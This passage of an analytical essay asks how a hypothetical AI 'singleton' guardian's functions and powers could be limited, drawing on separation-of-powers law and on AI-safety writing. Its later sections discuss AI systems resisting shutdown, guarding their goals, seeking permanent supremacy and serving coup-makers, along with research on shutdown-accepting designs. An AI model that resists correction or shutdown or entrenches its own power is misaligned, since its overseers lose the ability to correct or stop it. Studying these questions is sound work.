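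Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power because he thought the FTC was plainly within them. He left open the status of the Federal Reserve, which sets American monetary policy, and of judges in specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court. He also called *Humphrey's Executor* unworkable because lawyers couldn't agree whether it protected all agencies run by several members, only those balanced between the parties, or only those with little executive power.

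The uncertainty goes back at least to 1789, when Madison told Congress that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who was to rule on claims about public money, had partly judicial duties, and that there might be strong reasons why the president should not be able to remove him at will. The dissenters cited this in support of protecting officials from removal. The majority replied that Madison had actually proposed a fixed term that the president could cut short.

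### Can anyone defend the distinction?

Formalist judges, as in *Chadha* and *Slaughter*, classify an official's act and then ask whether the Constitution gives that kind of act to the official's branch. Functionalist judges, like the majority in *Morrison*, allow some mixing of functions and ask whether it impairs the core work of any branch. Strauss wanted judges to focus less on sorting every agency into a branch and more on each agency's relationship with Congress, the president and the courts, so that none of the three lost its essential role.

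Formalism gives officials a clear rule when a power is clearly legislative, executive or judicial. When it isn't, as in *Chadha*, the judge chooses a classification, which determines the rule, and the choice looks like a finding about the power itself. Functionalism works better for mixed agencies, but it also requires a definition, because nobody can tell whether the executive's core is intact without some idea of what the executive is for.

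The legal scholar Elizabeth Magill argued in two articles, from 2000 and 2001, that both schools rest on a mistake. In *The Real Separation in Separation of Powers Law* she criticised the assumption that keeping functions separate also keeps the branches in balance. A branch could do only its own kind of work and still dominate the others, or share its work and remain weak. In *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* she argued that lawyers can't measure the balance, and can't tell the functions apart in contested cases, the only ones where they need to. She also denied that a branch is a single actor with a single interest, since Congress has hundreds of rival members and the executive has thousands of offices. She proposed asking instead how authority is spread among individual decision-makers, such as presidents, committees, civil servants, judges and juries.

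The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that dividing power differs from separating functions, and in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice?* (2013) he defends separating functions for its own sake. He thinks power should reach people in steps. Lawmakers announce a general rule, people have a chance to adjust to it, officials apply it, and a court hears anyone who objects. If a ruler merges these steps, the person affected gets a decision without having had a rule to follow or a hearing to contest it. His account explains what went wrong for Chadha better than either label does, because the House gave him no hearing and no new rule. It also doesn't require every act to fit one category, as long as the steps are there.

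The German constitutional scholar Christoph Möllers starts from self-government in *The Three Branches* (2013). People govern themselves together by making laws, and individually by claiming their own rights in court, and each kind of self-government needs a suitable procedure. He treats the differences between the functions as matters of degree. Legislation tends to be general, to look forward and to be fairly free of earlier law. Judging tends to concern individuals, to look back and to be closely bound by law, and executive work lies between them. The House's resolution concerned six individuals, as a judgment would, but like legislation it looked forward, to where they might live, and no court could hold the House to the statute's criteria. The scale doesn't settle which function the House was performing, but it shows why capable judges disagreed.

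Magill is persuasive about the contested cases, and neither Waldron nor Möllers offers a test that would have decided the FTC's status. But their defences of the distinction between functions explain why lawyers kept it after so many failures to define it. It helps in designing procedures even when it can't settle lawsuits.

### What founders could take from the cases

Passing a tax law is clearly legislating, arresting a burglar is executing the law, and deciding a contract dispute is judging. The proposed functions of a singleton have clear cases too. Diverting an asteroid is threat-blocking, repairing a relay station is self-defence, assigning radio frequencies is coordination, and limiting a peaceful settlement that might one day refuse an order is rival prevention. But a settlement that secretly builds a powerful reactor could fall under all four. Better drafting won't remove such cases,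 so the founders need to say who classifies them.

Letting the singleton classify its own acts would be risky. Suppose its mandate requires a public hearing before it restricts a possible rival but allows it to act at once against a catastrophe. A singleton that wanted to ground a Martian fleet would be tempted to avoid the hearing by calling the fleet an impending catastrophe. Founders could remove this temptation by requiring any act that fits two descriptions to meet the limits attached to both. The House's resolution in *Chadha* would have violated both sets of limits, because it lacked the approval of the Senate and the president and was passed without a hearing. Requiring a hearing first could delay action against a rival that really was about to release a plague, so an exception could let the singleton act first and hold the hearing within a few days.

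Madison's other remedy was to set institutions against one another. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, so it could have one branch to write the rules on dangerous technology, another to enforce them and a third to hear complaints. The American cases suggest that whether these branches were really separate would depend on who could dismiss their officials. The justices of 1935 thought that officials can't be relied on to resist someone who can dismiss them at will. Roberts answered that officials whom the president can't dismiss tend to become subservient to Congress instead. A singleton's founders would face both problems, since overseers whom its leader couldn't dismiss would still have to answer to somebody.

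Locke's warning applies too. Founders could assign the writing and judging of rules to different bodies, but if they divided command of the armed forces, the two halves might become rivals. If they kept command undivided, the judges would depend on the commander choosing to obey them.

### Stages and aims

The comparison has an important limit, because legislating, executing and judging are mostly stages in governing, whereas a singleton's functions are aims, and pursuing any one of them can involve all three stages.

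| Aim | Making a rule | Carrying it out | Judging a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-blocking | Ban work on a deadly pathogen | Inspect laboratories | Decide whether a laboratory broke the ban |
| Rival prevention | Limit the size of shipyards | Measure shipyards and close the largest | Hear settlers who say their shipyard is within the limit |
| Self-defence | Forbid entry to relay stations | Guard the stations | Try the people accused of burning one down |
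| Coordination | Set fishing quotas | Count each fleet's catch | Decide whether a fleet took too much |

Lawyers' difficulty in separating legislative, executive and judicial power therefore doesn't prove that a singleton's purposes overlap. A judge could be unsure whether closing a shipyard was an executive or a judicial act and still be certain that its purpose was to hold back a rival. Purposes are harder to observe, though. Anyone could see that the House had acted alone and named six people, but an observer can't tell from a grounded fleet whether the singleton feared a plague or a competitor.

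Locke's federative power is closer to a singleton's functions, because he defines it by whom it concerns, namely outsiders. A singleton with no outsiders would have no use for it. But preventing rivals would bring it back, because the singleton would treat the settlers on Mars as Locke's governments treat foreigners, guessing at their plans instead of applying settled laws to what they have done. Founders who wanted everyone under the singleton to count as a member would have to publish the limits on shipyards in advance and apply them on Earth too.

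The United States Constitution also contains something closer to a mandate, a list of subjects on which Congress may legislate, including commerce among the states, coinage and piracy. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942) the Supreme Court upheld a penalty on an Ohio farmer who had grown more wheat than his quota, though he wanted the extra for use on his own farm. The Court reasoned that many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on carrying guns near schools, because the ban had too little to do with commerce. Both cases depended on how indirect the link between an act and a listed subject could be. A mandate that ignored combined effects would have spared a farmer like Filburn, but it would also stop a singleton from limiting emissions that are harmless from one chimney and harmful from many.

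## Which lower-level powers does each function need, and how far do they overlap?

A list of functions or subjects leaves open which powers an agency may use. In *Federalist No. 23*, Alexander Hamilton argued that a government responsible for common defence should have authority to raise armies and build fleets "without limitation", because nobody can foresee the dangers it will face or the means it will need. If his argument also applies to a singleton, its founders could choose its functions carefully and still restrict it very little.

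### Seven powers

The powers a singleton might hold fall roughly into seven kinds:

- Detection: finding out what people, machines and natural objects are doing.
- Classification: deciding whether a particular activity is one the singleton forbids.
- Interdiction: stopping an activity by force.
- Rule-making: telling people in advance what they must or may not do.
- Dispute settlement: ruling between other parties who make competing claims.
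- Raising resources: obtaining money, materials and labour, whether by tax, trade or ownership.
- Security: keeping the agency safe from attack and from capture, which means somebody taking control of its decisions.

Security is a power and self-defence is a function, although the same guard may be involved in both. He exercises the power of security whatever the reason for posting him, but he carries out self-defence only if the mandate makes the agency's survival an aim.

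Planners with narrow aims have asked for nearly all seven powers. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), an American plan to stop nations from making atomic bombs, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium, search continuously for new deposits, run the plants that make bomb material, license safer reactors, inspect, and do its own research on atomic explosives. In the published version, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the government committee that received the plan wrote that it preferred the plan to an agency with "merely police-like powers".

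The board that drafted the plan thought inspection alone would fail if rival nations kept running dangerous plants themselves, so it wanted to ban national operations whatever their motive. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a warning in itself, and inspectors don't have to find out whether a nation's ore goes to peaceful uses. A wide ban on a few materials can therefore replace much closer surveillance of people.

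The forum post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) whose only purpose is to keep world peace. It would watch for invasions and bioterrorism, warn invaders, and if necessary destroy their weapons without injuring anyone. But it would also audit or prevent comparable AIs, earn resources in the world economy, improve itself, and resist unauthorised changes to its aims. It would even block premature claims to distant space and stop states from using extortion in negotiations, tasks that concern fair dealing as much as peace.

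The table shows how much each of the four functions depends on each of the seven powers. A power is "needed" if an important part of the function would fail without it, and "useful" if it helps but the singleton could manage without it.

| Power | Threat-blocking | Rival prevention | Self-defence | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed, because some parties gain by cheating secretly |
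| Classification | Needed | Needed, to decide how much growth is too much | Needed, to tell a lawful change of its rules from a coup | Needed, to decide what counts as cheating |
| Interdiction | Needed | Needed, in case a polity ignores a limit | Needed, because repairs can't outlast an army | Needed, for arms races that one cheat could win before anybody punished it |
| Rule-making | Needed, to limit emissions that do harm only in total | Useful, because the singleton could restrict growing polities one at a time | Useful, because locked doors work without a law against trespass | Needed |
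| Dispute settlement | Useful, because the singleton can disarm two enemies without judging their quarrel | Unnecessary, if neither party could become a rival | Useful, because people who can win a case have less reason to rebel | Needed, wherever the parties disagree about shares |
| Raising resources | Needed | Needed, to stay ahead | Needed, for guards and repairs | Needed, for inspectors |
| Security | Needed, or a plotter could disable the agency first | Needed, because a rival could win by capturing the agency | Needed | Needed, because a captured enforcer would favour its captors |

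Of the 28 marks, 23 are "needed", partly because the definition is broad. An agency that only diverted asteroids could do without most of these powers.

The link between threat-blocking and security is the most debatable. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the board didn't think the Authority could defend a plant by force against the country around it, and suggested a token guard at most. It proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among nations instead, so that a nation that seized the ones on its territory would gain no advantage, and the others would have a year or more to respond before it had enough bombs to affect a war. People would keep some protection even if the Authority collapsed. This works only if other nations are strong enough to respond. Under a singleton nobody else is, so a threat-blocking singleton has to be able to protect itself.

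### One weapon, four reasons to stop it

Suppose a state secretly builds a weapon that could destroy the singleton and a third of humanity. The singleton's inspectors find the factory, its officials decide the work is forbidden, and its drones wreck the production line.

Each of the four functions gives a reason for the raid. Threat-blocking applies because the weapon could kill more than twice as many people as Bostrom's threshold for devastation requires, though a singleton limited to preventing extinction would need evidence that the attack might lead to it. Rival prevention applies because a state that can threaten to destroy the singleton can refuse its orders. Self-defence clearly applies. Coordination applies because neighbours who hear of the weapon will want their own, though all of them would prefer that nobody had one.

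From the next morning, the functions give the singleton reasons to do different things. Threat-blocking is a reason to hunt for copies of the design and then leave the state alone. Rival prevention is a reason to limit the state's heavy industry as well, including factories that make only tractors. For self-defence, the singleton might move its headquarters underground, which would not help the neighbours. Coordination is a reason to run inspections that convince the neighbours they needn't arm.

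### Four cases that need only one function

Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth. Every state has offered to pay its share of the cost of diverting it, but only the singleton has a rocket that would work. Nobody is cheating or growing too strong, and the singleton has a safe copy of its own machinery on the Moon, so only threat-blocking gives it a reason to launch. In a note to his paper on vulnerable worlds, Bostrom points out that a civilisation can remove some natural dangers, such as meteors, once its technology passes a certain level. To divert the asteroid, the singleton would need telescopes and rockets, but no informers, courts or police.

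Overusing antibiotics is a coordination failure. Each patient or farmer who uses a little more gains slightly, but the extra use helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes the drugs less useful to everyone. Suppose the extra deaths would be far below any threshold for devastation. No user wants to overrule the singleton or damage it, so only the coordination function applies. The singleton would need sales records, quotas and fines, and some way of deciding how much a poor country with many infections should get.

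The peaceful settlement on Mars, which could one day refuse an order, calls only for rival prevention, because its people have permanently bound themselves not to attack anyone and have no treaty to break.

Finally, suppose thieves strip the copper cooling pipes from one of the singleton's twenty computing centres and sell them for scrap. The other nineteen take over the work, so no plot goes unnoticed. The thieves are not rivals, and they are happy with the result. Apart from any ordinary law it enforces, the singleton's only reason to catch them is self-defence.

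### The six pairs

Each of these cases requires one function and none of the other three. All six pairs therefore pass the independence test in both directions. The table gives the results of the other three tests.

| Pair | Means: can an agency have the powers for one and lack those for the other? | Completion: do they end under different conditions? | Conflict: can they require opposite acts? |
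|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-blocking and rival prevention | Yes: it has rockets for asteroids but no say over shipyards | Only if supremacy is an aim in itself | Yes: a growing polity could stop a plague if the singleton let it expand its vaccine factories |
| Threat-blocking and self-defence | Yes: the Authority of 1946 had wide powers and a token guard | Only if survival is an aim in itself | Yes: the singleton is the threat |
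| Threat-blocking and coordination | Yes: it can enforce fishing quotas but not find a lone bomb-maker | Yes: cheating may stop paying while new pathogens still appear | Yes: states want to share a cheap way to enrich uranium |
| Rival prevention and self-defence | Yes: it has a repair crew but can't limit shipyards | Only if supremacy or survival is an aim in itself | Yes: distant branches could outlive a disaster but might become rivals |
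| Rival prevention and coordination | Yes, but clearly in one direction only | Only if supremacy is an aim in itself | Yes: ten polities want to federate |
| Self-defence and coordination | Yes: it has a fortress but no inspectors | Only if survival is an aim in itself | Yes: the parties to a treaty insist on inspecting the singleton's computers |

Completion is the weakest of the tests because threat-blocking and coordination are the only pair it separates outright. For the other pairs, the result depends on whether the founders made supremacy or survival an aim in itself, or whether the agency has come to treat it as one.

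Under the means test, an agency could have the powers needed to prevent rivals but lack those needed for coordination. For example, it could keep every other power weak without knowing who was overusing antibiotics. The reverse is harder to imagine, because an agency that can hold the strongest party to a treaty can already overrule that party. An agency that isn't supreme could enforce rules among weak parties, but not a disarmament treaty between very powerful ones.

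The functions can conflict. Bostrom discusses enriching uranium with lasers, which might make nuclear power slightly cheaper but would also make bombs easier to build. He thinks the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder. Suppose that several states have each discovered part of a cheap method and are keeping it secret, though all of them would gain from cheaper power and none of them worries about terrorists. By their own standards this is a coordination failure, which the singleton should solve by helping them pool their knowledge. But to block the threat, it should help them keep their secrets or, better, destroy the plans.

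The ten polities are each too small to run a good university or a modern port. Federating would let them stop duplicating one another's work, but together they would match the singleton's strength. The singleton would therefore have reason to allow the federation for the sake of coordination and reason to block it to prevent a rival. Under the night-watchman proposal, the guardian would let states form a world government as long as nobody forced them, but it would stop anyone from building a comparable AI outside its control. Its rival prevention would be narrower, covering AIs but not governments.

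### When the singleton is the threat

The sharpest conflict is between threat-blocking and self-defence. Suppose a singleton keeps a nuclear arsenal to deter cheating, and its engineers find a fault in the launch system that they can fix only by shutting down the whole agency. Each year the fault has a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that would devastate civilisation. The singleton prevents every other catastrophe, which would otherwise have a combined chance of 0.3 per cent a year.

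Threat-blocking then requires the singleton to shut itself down, because that would cut the yearly risk by 70 per cent. If the other dangers came to 3 per cent a year, threat-blocking would require it to keep operating despite its fault. Self-defence requires it to keep operating in both cases, because the aim is the agency's survival, regardless of the risk to everyone else. The two aims can therefore conflict, and a mandate that contains both needs a rule for which comes first.

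The case is more confusing when a special interest captures a singleton and takes over its decisions. If the captors seized control illegally, defending the agency's rules means expelling them, so self-defence and threat-blocking require the same action. If they won control through the agency's own procedures, its rules are intact, and self-defence protects the captors.

If self-defence were only a means to threat-blocking, whether the singleton continued would depend on comparing the risks. But somebody has to estimate the 1 per cent and the 0.3 per cent, and neither officials who would lose their posts nor a machine that had come to value its own survival would be a good judge. The night-watchman post leaves retirement to a procedure agreed in advance, and suggests requiring a consensus of the major powers. That takes the decision away from the guardian, but a single power that benefited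 from a dangerous guardian could block its retirement.

### What shared powers show

The sociologist Charles Tilly gives historical evidence that functions can share their means without merging. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he lists four things that states characteristically do with organised violence: fight rivals abroad, subdue rivals at home, protect their clients from enemies, and extract the resources for the other three. All four depend on concentrating the means of coercion, and success at one usually strengthens the others. Yet each produced its own organisations. War abroad produced armies and navies, subduing rivals at home produced lasting instruments of surveillance, protection added courts and representative assemblies, and extraction created tax offices.

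Tilly says that these activities "overlap incompletely". A war against a foreign city's merchants also protects the merchants at home, but when a state favours one class, subduing its rivals can leave other classes less protected. His list mixes functions with lower-level powers, because extraction is a power that serves the other three activities. His evidence comes mainly from European states that grew by fighting one another, so it can't show how a singleton would develop, but it does show that one army can serve several distinct purposes.

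Because the functions share powers, limiting a singleton's mandate only by function constrains it less. If the founders deleted rival prevention or self-defence, the singleton would lose no power, because threat-blocking needs every power that those functions need. Deleting coordination would remove only the need for dispute settlement, which would still be useful. A singleton with threat-blocking as its only function would still watch people, ban activities, use force, make rules, collect resources and guard itself.

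Powers can also outlast the emergency that justified them. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, and Tilly reports that states' revenue and spending rarely returned to their old levels after a war. A singleton that raised taxes to stop a plague might keep them high afterwards and spend the money on other things.

In the passage from *The Federalist Papers*, Hamilton allows one exception to his argument, saying that authority can have limits if the dangers are "reducible within certain determinate limits". The 1946 plan tried to limit authority on this basis. Nobody could build a bomb without uranium or thorium, so the plan could confine the Authority's strongest powers to those materials and the plants that processed them, and leave most other research to nations and private laboratories.

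Limiting what a power may be used *on* therefore achieves more than limiting what it is *for*. A guardian that may watch only the sky and uranium mines can't trace antibiotics or measure shipyards, whatever its officials want. The night-watchman post suggests something similar, with separate AI systems to guard against biological threats, stop unsafe AI, and negotiate between countries. It also considers having one system decide what to do, a second check whether the mandate allows it, and a third act.

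The drawback is that new dangers can arise that aren't on the list. The 1946 board expected that discoveries might make other materials dangerous, and it wanted the Authority to study explosives so that it would be the first to know. If that happened, the safeguards would have to expand. The board left open which decisions about expanding them would need the consent of individual nations, which would go to a body such as the Security Council, and which the Authority could make alone.

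### Which power to withhold

If founders want to disable one function and leave the rest working, dispute settlement is the best candidate. Without it, a singleton could still publish radio frequencies and enforce shares the founders had fixed, but it couldn't divide anything new among parties who disagreed, which would end most of its coordination work. The other three functions would survive. The singleton could prevent a war by disarming both sides without deciding who owned the disputed province. It could prevent runaway warming by imposing the same limit on everyone's emissions without considering any country's claim to a larger share, though that might be unfair.

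Removing any whole power that rival prevention needs would also disable threat-blocking, which needs the same powers. Founders could disable rival prevention alone by withholding part of one power, the permission to classify growth itself as forbidden. The singleton could still ban dangerous weapons, arrest saboteurs and catch cheats. It could inspect a Martian shipyard for warheads but couldn't close it for being too large. Self-defence is harder to remove in this way, since an agency without security would soon be useless for everything else. And if the singleton couldn't restrict growth, its other functions would work only until some polity became strong enough to turn the inspectors away.

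## Does every mandate turn into keeping permanent supremacy?

If every function fails once somebody can turn the inspectors away, a singleton's real job may be to stay stronger than everyone else, whatever mandate its founders wrote. The argument uses two ideas from writing about advanced AI: decisive strategic advantage and instrumental convergence.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other areas large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The lead required depends on the opposition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may also be much harder than threatening to destroy it, because a ruler may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present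 ones.

A country or group can have a decisive advantage and not use it. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military lead, or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to launch or threaten a first strike, but it did neither. Bostrom explains such restraint partly by the likely losses and the uncertainty, and partly by conspirators' fear of each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out the remaining twenty-five, and so on. Each of the hundred therefore has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI has no partners to fear, which is one reason Bostrom expects it to be more likely than a human group to use its advantage to form a singleton.

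### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reasons to seek the same means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The published version (Omohundro 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that would resist being turned off and would break into other machines to copy itself. It would do this without any hostility to people, because it cannot win games while switched off.

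Bostrom's (2012) version of the thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that some intermediate goals make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He avoids calling these goals "drives" because the word suggests an urge. Most people have a good reason to fill in their tax returns, he says, without having any drive to do it. Even a very modest final goal can lead an agent to gather resources without limit. An agent that wants to make 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep gathering resources to count them again, because each check makes it slightly more certain that it succeeded and uses up nothing it cares about.

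### The collapse argument

Applied to a singleton's mandate, these ideas give the following argument:

1. A standing function requires the singleton to remain able to perform it.
2. Anything that could become able to stop the singleton endangers the function.
3. The singleton must therefore prevent such things from arising for as long as the function lasts.
4. Every mandate with a standing function therefore contains the same instruction, to stay supreme for ever.

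A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, argued informally that even an AI that only wanted to protect humanity would need strong egoistic traits to remain superior to later AIs.

Step 1 is true only if nobody else can take over the job. Blocking plagues requires somebody who can block them, but that needn't be the singleton that started the work. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals a more fundamental aim than survival for software agents, which can copy themselves or move to new machines. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals destroys itself so that the stronger can take control.

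Step 2 treats the ability to interfere as a danger, whatever else the other party might do with it. Suppose that a singleton working alone misses 10 per cent of plots to release a plague. A strong neighbour with its own inspectors would also miss 10 per cent, independently, so only 1 per cent would escape both. Suppose also that there is a 2 per cent chance of the neighbour turning hostile and disabling the singleton, after which every plot would succeed. The chance that a plot succeeds is then about 3 per cent with the neighbour and 10 per cent without it, so the neighbour makes plagues less likely even though it endangers the singleton. The singleton could try hiring the neighbour's inspectors, but they might start to miss the same plots it does once they answered to its officials.

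Step 3 assumes that preventing a possible opponent does less harm than tolerating it. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI that might lose a conflict has less reason to start one, and that the choice depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperating compared with fighting. A threat-blocker should reason the same way. If attacking a growing polity carries a 5 per cent chance of a devastating war and leaving it alone carries a 2 per cent chance, the threat-blocker should leave the polity alone.

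This objection weakens as the singleton's lead grows. Bostrom imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm all the others by pressing a button, without injuring anyone. Prevention would require very little of such a nation, so it could keep eliminating ever smaller risks, like the agent that keeps counting its paperclips. The argument is most persuasive for a singleton with a decisive strategic advantage, which is also the kind founders would find hardest to correct.

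Step 4 depends on how many possible opponents the singleton has to worry about. An agency that only diverts asteroids needs to stop people from sabotaging its rockets, and hardly anybody would want to sabotage them. An agency that enforces disarmament has to be stronger than the armies it disarms. The two instructions become the same only if the asteroid agency must also guard against everyone who *could* wreck a rocket. One commenter on *Superintelligence 7* proposed a singleton that could only prevent harmful evolution. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that he wasn't sure what this would mean. His doubt seems fair, because a singleton that couldn't stop an army could do its job only as long as armies allowed it to.

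### One function or one shared means?

Even if all four steps were sound, they would show only that the functions depend on supremacy, not that the functions are identical. A night watchman and a night nurse both have to stay awake, but their jobs are different. Similarly, a supreme singleton whose function is threat-blocking would still have to divert asteroids, and one whose function is coordination would still have to ration antibiotics.

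A threat-blocker that keeps supremacy only as a means should let another agency overtake it when that agency would prevent more catastrophes, whereas a singleton whose function is supremacy should never do so. The founders might not find out which kind they had built until such an agency appeared, because both kinds would watch their rivals, gather resources and guard their computers while they were still insecure.

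### Ways to avoid permanent supremacy

Bostrom's argument for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future, so a guardian that had finished its task would not have this reason to survive. A guardian that diverts one asteroid, or performs a pivotal act that actually ends a danger, does not need supremacy afterwards. Its founders would have to specify how sure it must be that the task is done before it stops, perhaps 99.9 per cent. Otherwise, it might stay in power forever to check that the asteroid had gone.

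A fixed term, like the 200 years Goertzel gave his Nanny, is harder to word. A guardian told to prevent catastrophes before 2300 has no reason to remove a bomb set to explode in 2301. If its job until 2300 is instead to reduce the risk of catastrophe at any date, even after it leaves, it has a reason to impose permanent controls on everybody shortly before leaving.

Founders could also ask for enough security instead of as much as possible, for example by telling the singleton to keep the risk of another power overruling it below 1 per cent a century and then leave people alone. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 7* suggested that a guardian with a large enough head start in hardware could let a dangerous AI project finish and then contain the result. This would spare people much interference, but a 1 per cent risk each century compounds to about 40 per cent over 5,000 years. The guardian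 would also have to keep its head start, either by growing as fast as everyone else or by slowing them down.

Accepting a successor is a natural choice for a singleton that values its function more than itself. But it would be hard to judge whether the successor really has the same aim, since a usurper would claim to. The singleton would have to keep enough power to reject impostors until the handover, and its successor would need the same power afterwards. The position would therefore stay supreme permanently, even if different agencies held it over time.

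Several guardians might check one another. In a 2007 talk at Stanford, which a commenter on *Superintelligence 7* transcribed, Omohundro proposed a large population of AIs and humans living under one constitution. Humans probably couldn't monitor AIs that think much faster than they do, but other AIs could, and each would have an interest in stopping lawbreakers. Suppose each of three guardians has a 10 per cent chance of turning tyrannical in a century, and any two can restrain the third. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least two turn is 2.8 per cent. If all three run on the same flawed software and so fail together, the chance is still 10 per cent. The guardians might also deadlock while a plague spread, and as a group they would still have to stay stronger than any outsider.

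### A guardian that accepts shutdown

The most direct way to limit supremacy is to build a guardian that lets people switch it off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls designing such agents the shutdown problem. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises three theorems he has proved about how hard this is. They show that agents that satisfy modest-looking conditions of rational choice will often try to prevent the button press, or sometimes to cause it, even when doing so hinders their other goals.

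Current AI systems have shown something similar. According to the title of a paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), incomplete tasks lead some of the most advanced language models to resist shutdown. Researchers disagree about whether training will fix this. Christiano thinks that an AI which accepts correction will tend to become more correctable, so its designers needn't get everything right at first. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that advanced agents will by default treat their goals as settled, but concedes that no result has yet answered the question.

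A threat-blocking guardian is a particularly hard case. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a strict standard from Carey and Everitt that requires, among other things, that shutting the agent down is never harmful. A guardian that is the only thing preventing a plague fails this requirement, because shutting it down would let the plague spread. The founders would need to have a replacement ready before anyone shut it down. They would also need to know that every part of it had stopped. *Human Control* (2023) treats an AI as shut down only if any subordinate agents it has created have shut down too, which for a singleton would include every automatic inspector and drone.

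Another proposal, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), is to give an AI the main goal of being switched off, so that it does useful work only as a secondary goal or as a way of earning its shutdown. A weak system can't switch itself off, so it does the work. A very capable one may switch itself off at once, which does no harm provided that it doesn't destroy the world or release other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off. This might be a good safety device for a laboratory, but it suits a singleton badly, because an AI strong enough to overrule everybody could probably also switch itself off, and would do so immediately instead of doing its job.

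*Revisiting the shutdown problem* proposes a more useful change, requiring obedience only in specified circumstances. The founders could list the requests that count, such as one from two-thirds of an elected assembly, and let the guardian resist any others. The paper also drops Thornley's ban on encouraging shutdown, so a singleton that discovered a dangerous fault in itself could ask the assembly to switch it off. But the guardian would have to decide whether the assembly's election was fair, and a guardian that wanted to stay in power could always find something wrong with it.

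A guardian with one of these features may or may not still be a singleton. Bostrom's definition depends on what an agency can do, so a guardian that could resist shutdown but accepts it still qualifies.

| Feature | Who stays supreme, and for how long | Still a singleton? |
|---|---|---|
| One job that ends | The guardian, until the job is done | Yes, until then |
| Fixed term | The guardian, until the date | Yes, until then |
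| Enough security instead of the maximum | The guardian, probably for centuries | Yes, while nobody can overrule it |
| Acceptable successor | Whoever holds the post | Yes, though the agency changes |
| Shutdown on a valid request | The guardian, until the request comes | Yes, if it could have refused; otherwise only together with whoever can switch it off |
| Several guardians | The group | Yes, if they behave roughly like one agent, as EA Forum's loose definition requires; no, if each pursues its own aims |

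### Who holds the switch?

An obedient guardian gives enormous power to the people it obeys, who are the focus of recent work on AI and politics. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that even a superintelligence under full human control would threaten liberal democracy, because one company, project leader or part of the security establishment would gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds the danger of a "snap coup", in which an engineer or hacker with a hidden way into the system takes control of it and so of the state. Such people would have their own reasons to make their supremacy permanent, whatever the mandate.

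Supremacy can arise without anyone planning it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a government could come to depend on a company's AI for critical strategic operations and so lose power to the company unintentionally. A small lead might also widen without any wrongdoing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a group that is further along the same growth curve becomes larger relative to those behind it. Suppose that an economy's size is 100 divided by the number of years left before growth would become infinite, and that one group is a year ahead of another. When the second group has 100 years left, the first is about 1 per cent larger. When the second has two years left, the first is twice as large, and when it has 1.1 years left, the first is eleven times as large. No real economy could follow this curve to the end, but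 the leader might gain a decisive advantage well before then.

These accounts describe how people might gain supremacy, but whether they could keep it is a separate question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanence must explain why the available means of correction would fail. For a singleton, part of the explanation is that, by definition, nobody outside it can step in. Opposition inside it, such as officials who refuse orders, could still correct it, unless machines had replaced the officials.

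### Could supremacy last?

The collapse argument assumes a singleton could stay supreme if it tried. Bostrom thinks one might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could prevent every internal challenge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes the prediction that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships".

Wolf Tivy's 2023 Palladium essay *God Hates Singletons* argues that no singleton can last. Any set of values relies on assumptions about the world, and a singleton that transforms the world undermines its own assumptions. Tivy's example is American liberty, which was a clear idea in the eighteenth century and has since become ambiguous, partly through its own success. A large agency must also divide its work among parts, and each part develops interests of its own, as armies, cities and intelligence services do. States hold such factions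 together by pointing to an enemy, but a singleton has no outside enemy. Tivy argues that mathematics can't guarantee stable goals either, because results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself, and researchers who hoped to design an agent with provably stable goals have given up.

The argument about factions is the best of these, though its evidence comes from human minds and human states. A machine made of identical copies might have fewer internal conflicts. Bostrom suggests that a machine could also protect its goals by proofreading each copy of its software several times and using error-correcting codes. That would prevent accidental changes, but it would not settle what "liberty" should mean in a world the machine's founders never imagined. The mathematical argument proves less than Tivy wants, because a system that can't prove it will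 stay reliable may stay reliable anyway, just as many bridges have lasted without such a proof. He also doesn't say how long the decay would take, and a tyranny that lasted 10,000 years would be a disaster even if it eventually fell apart.

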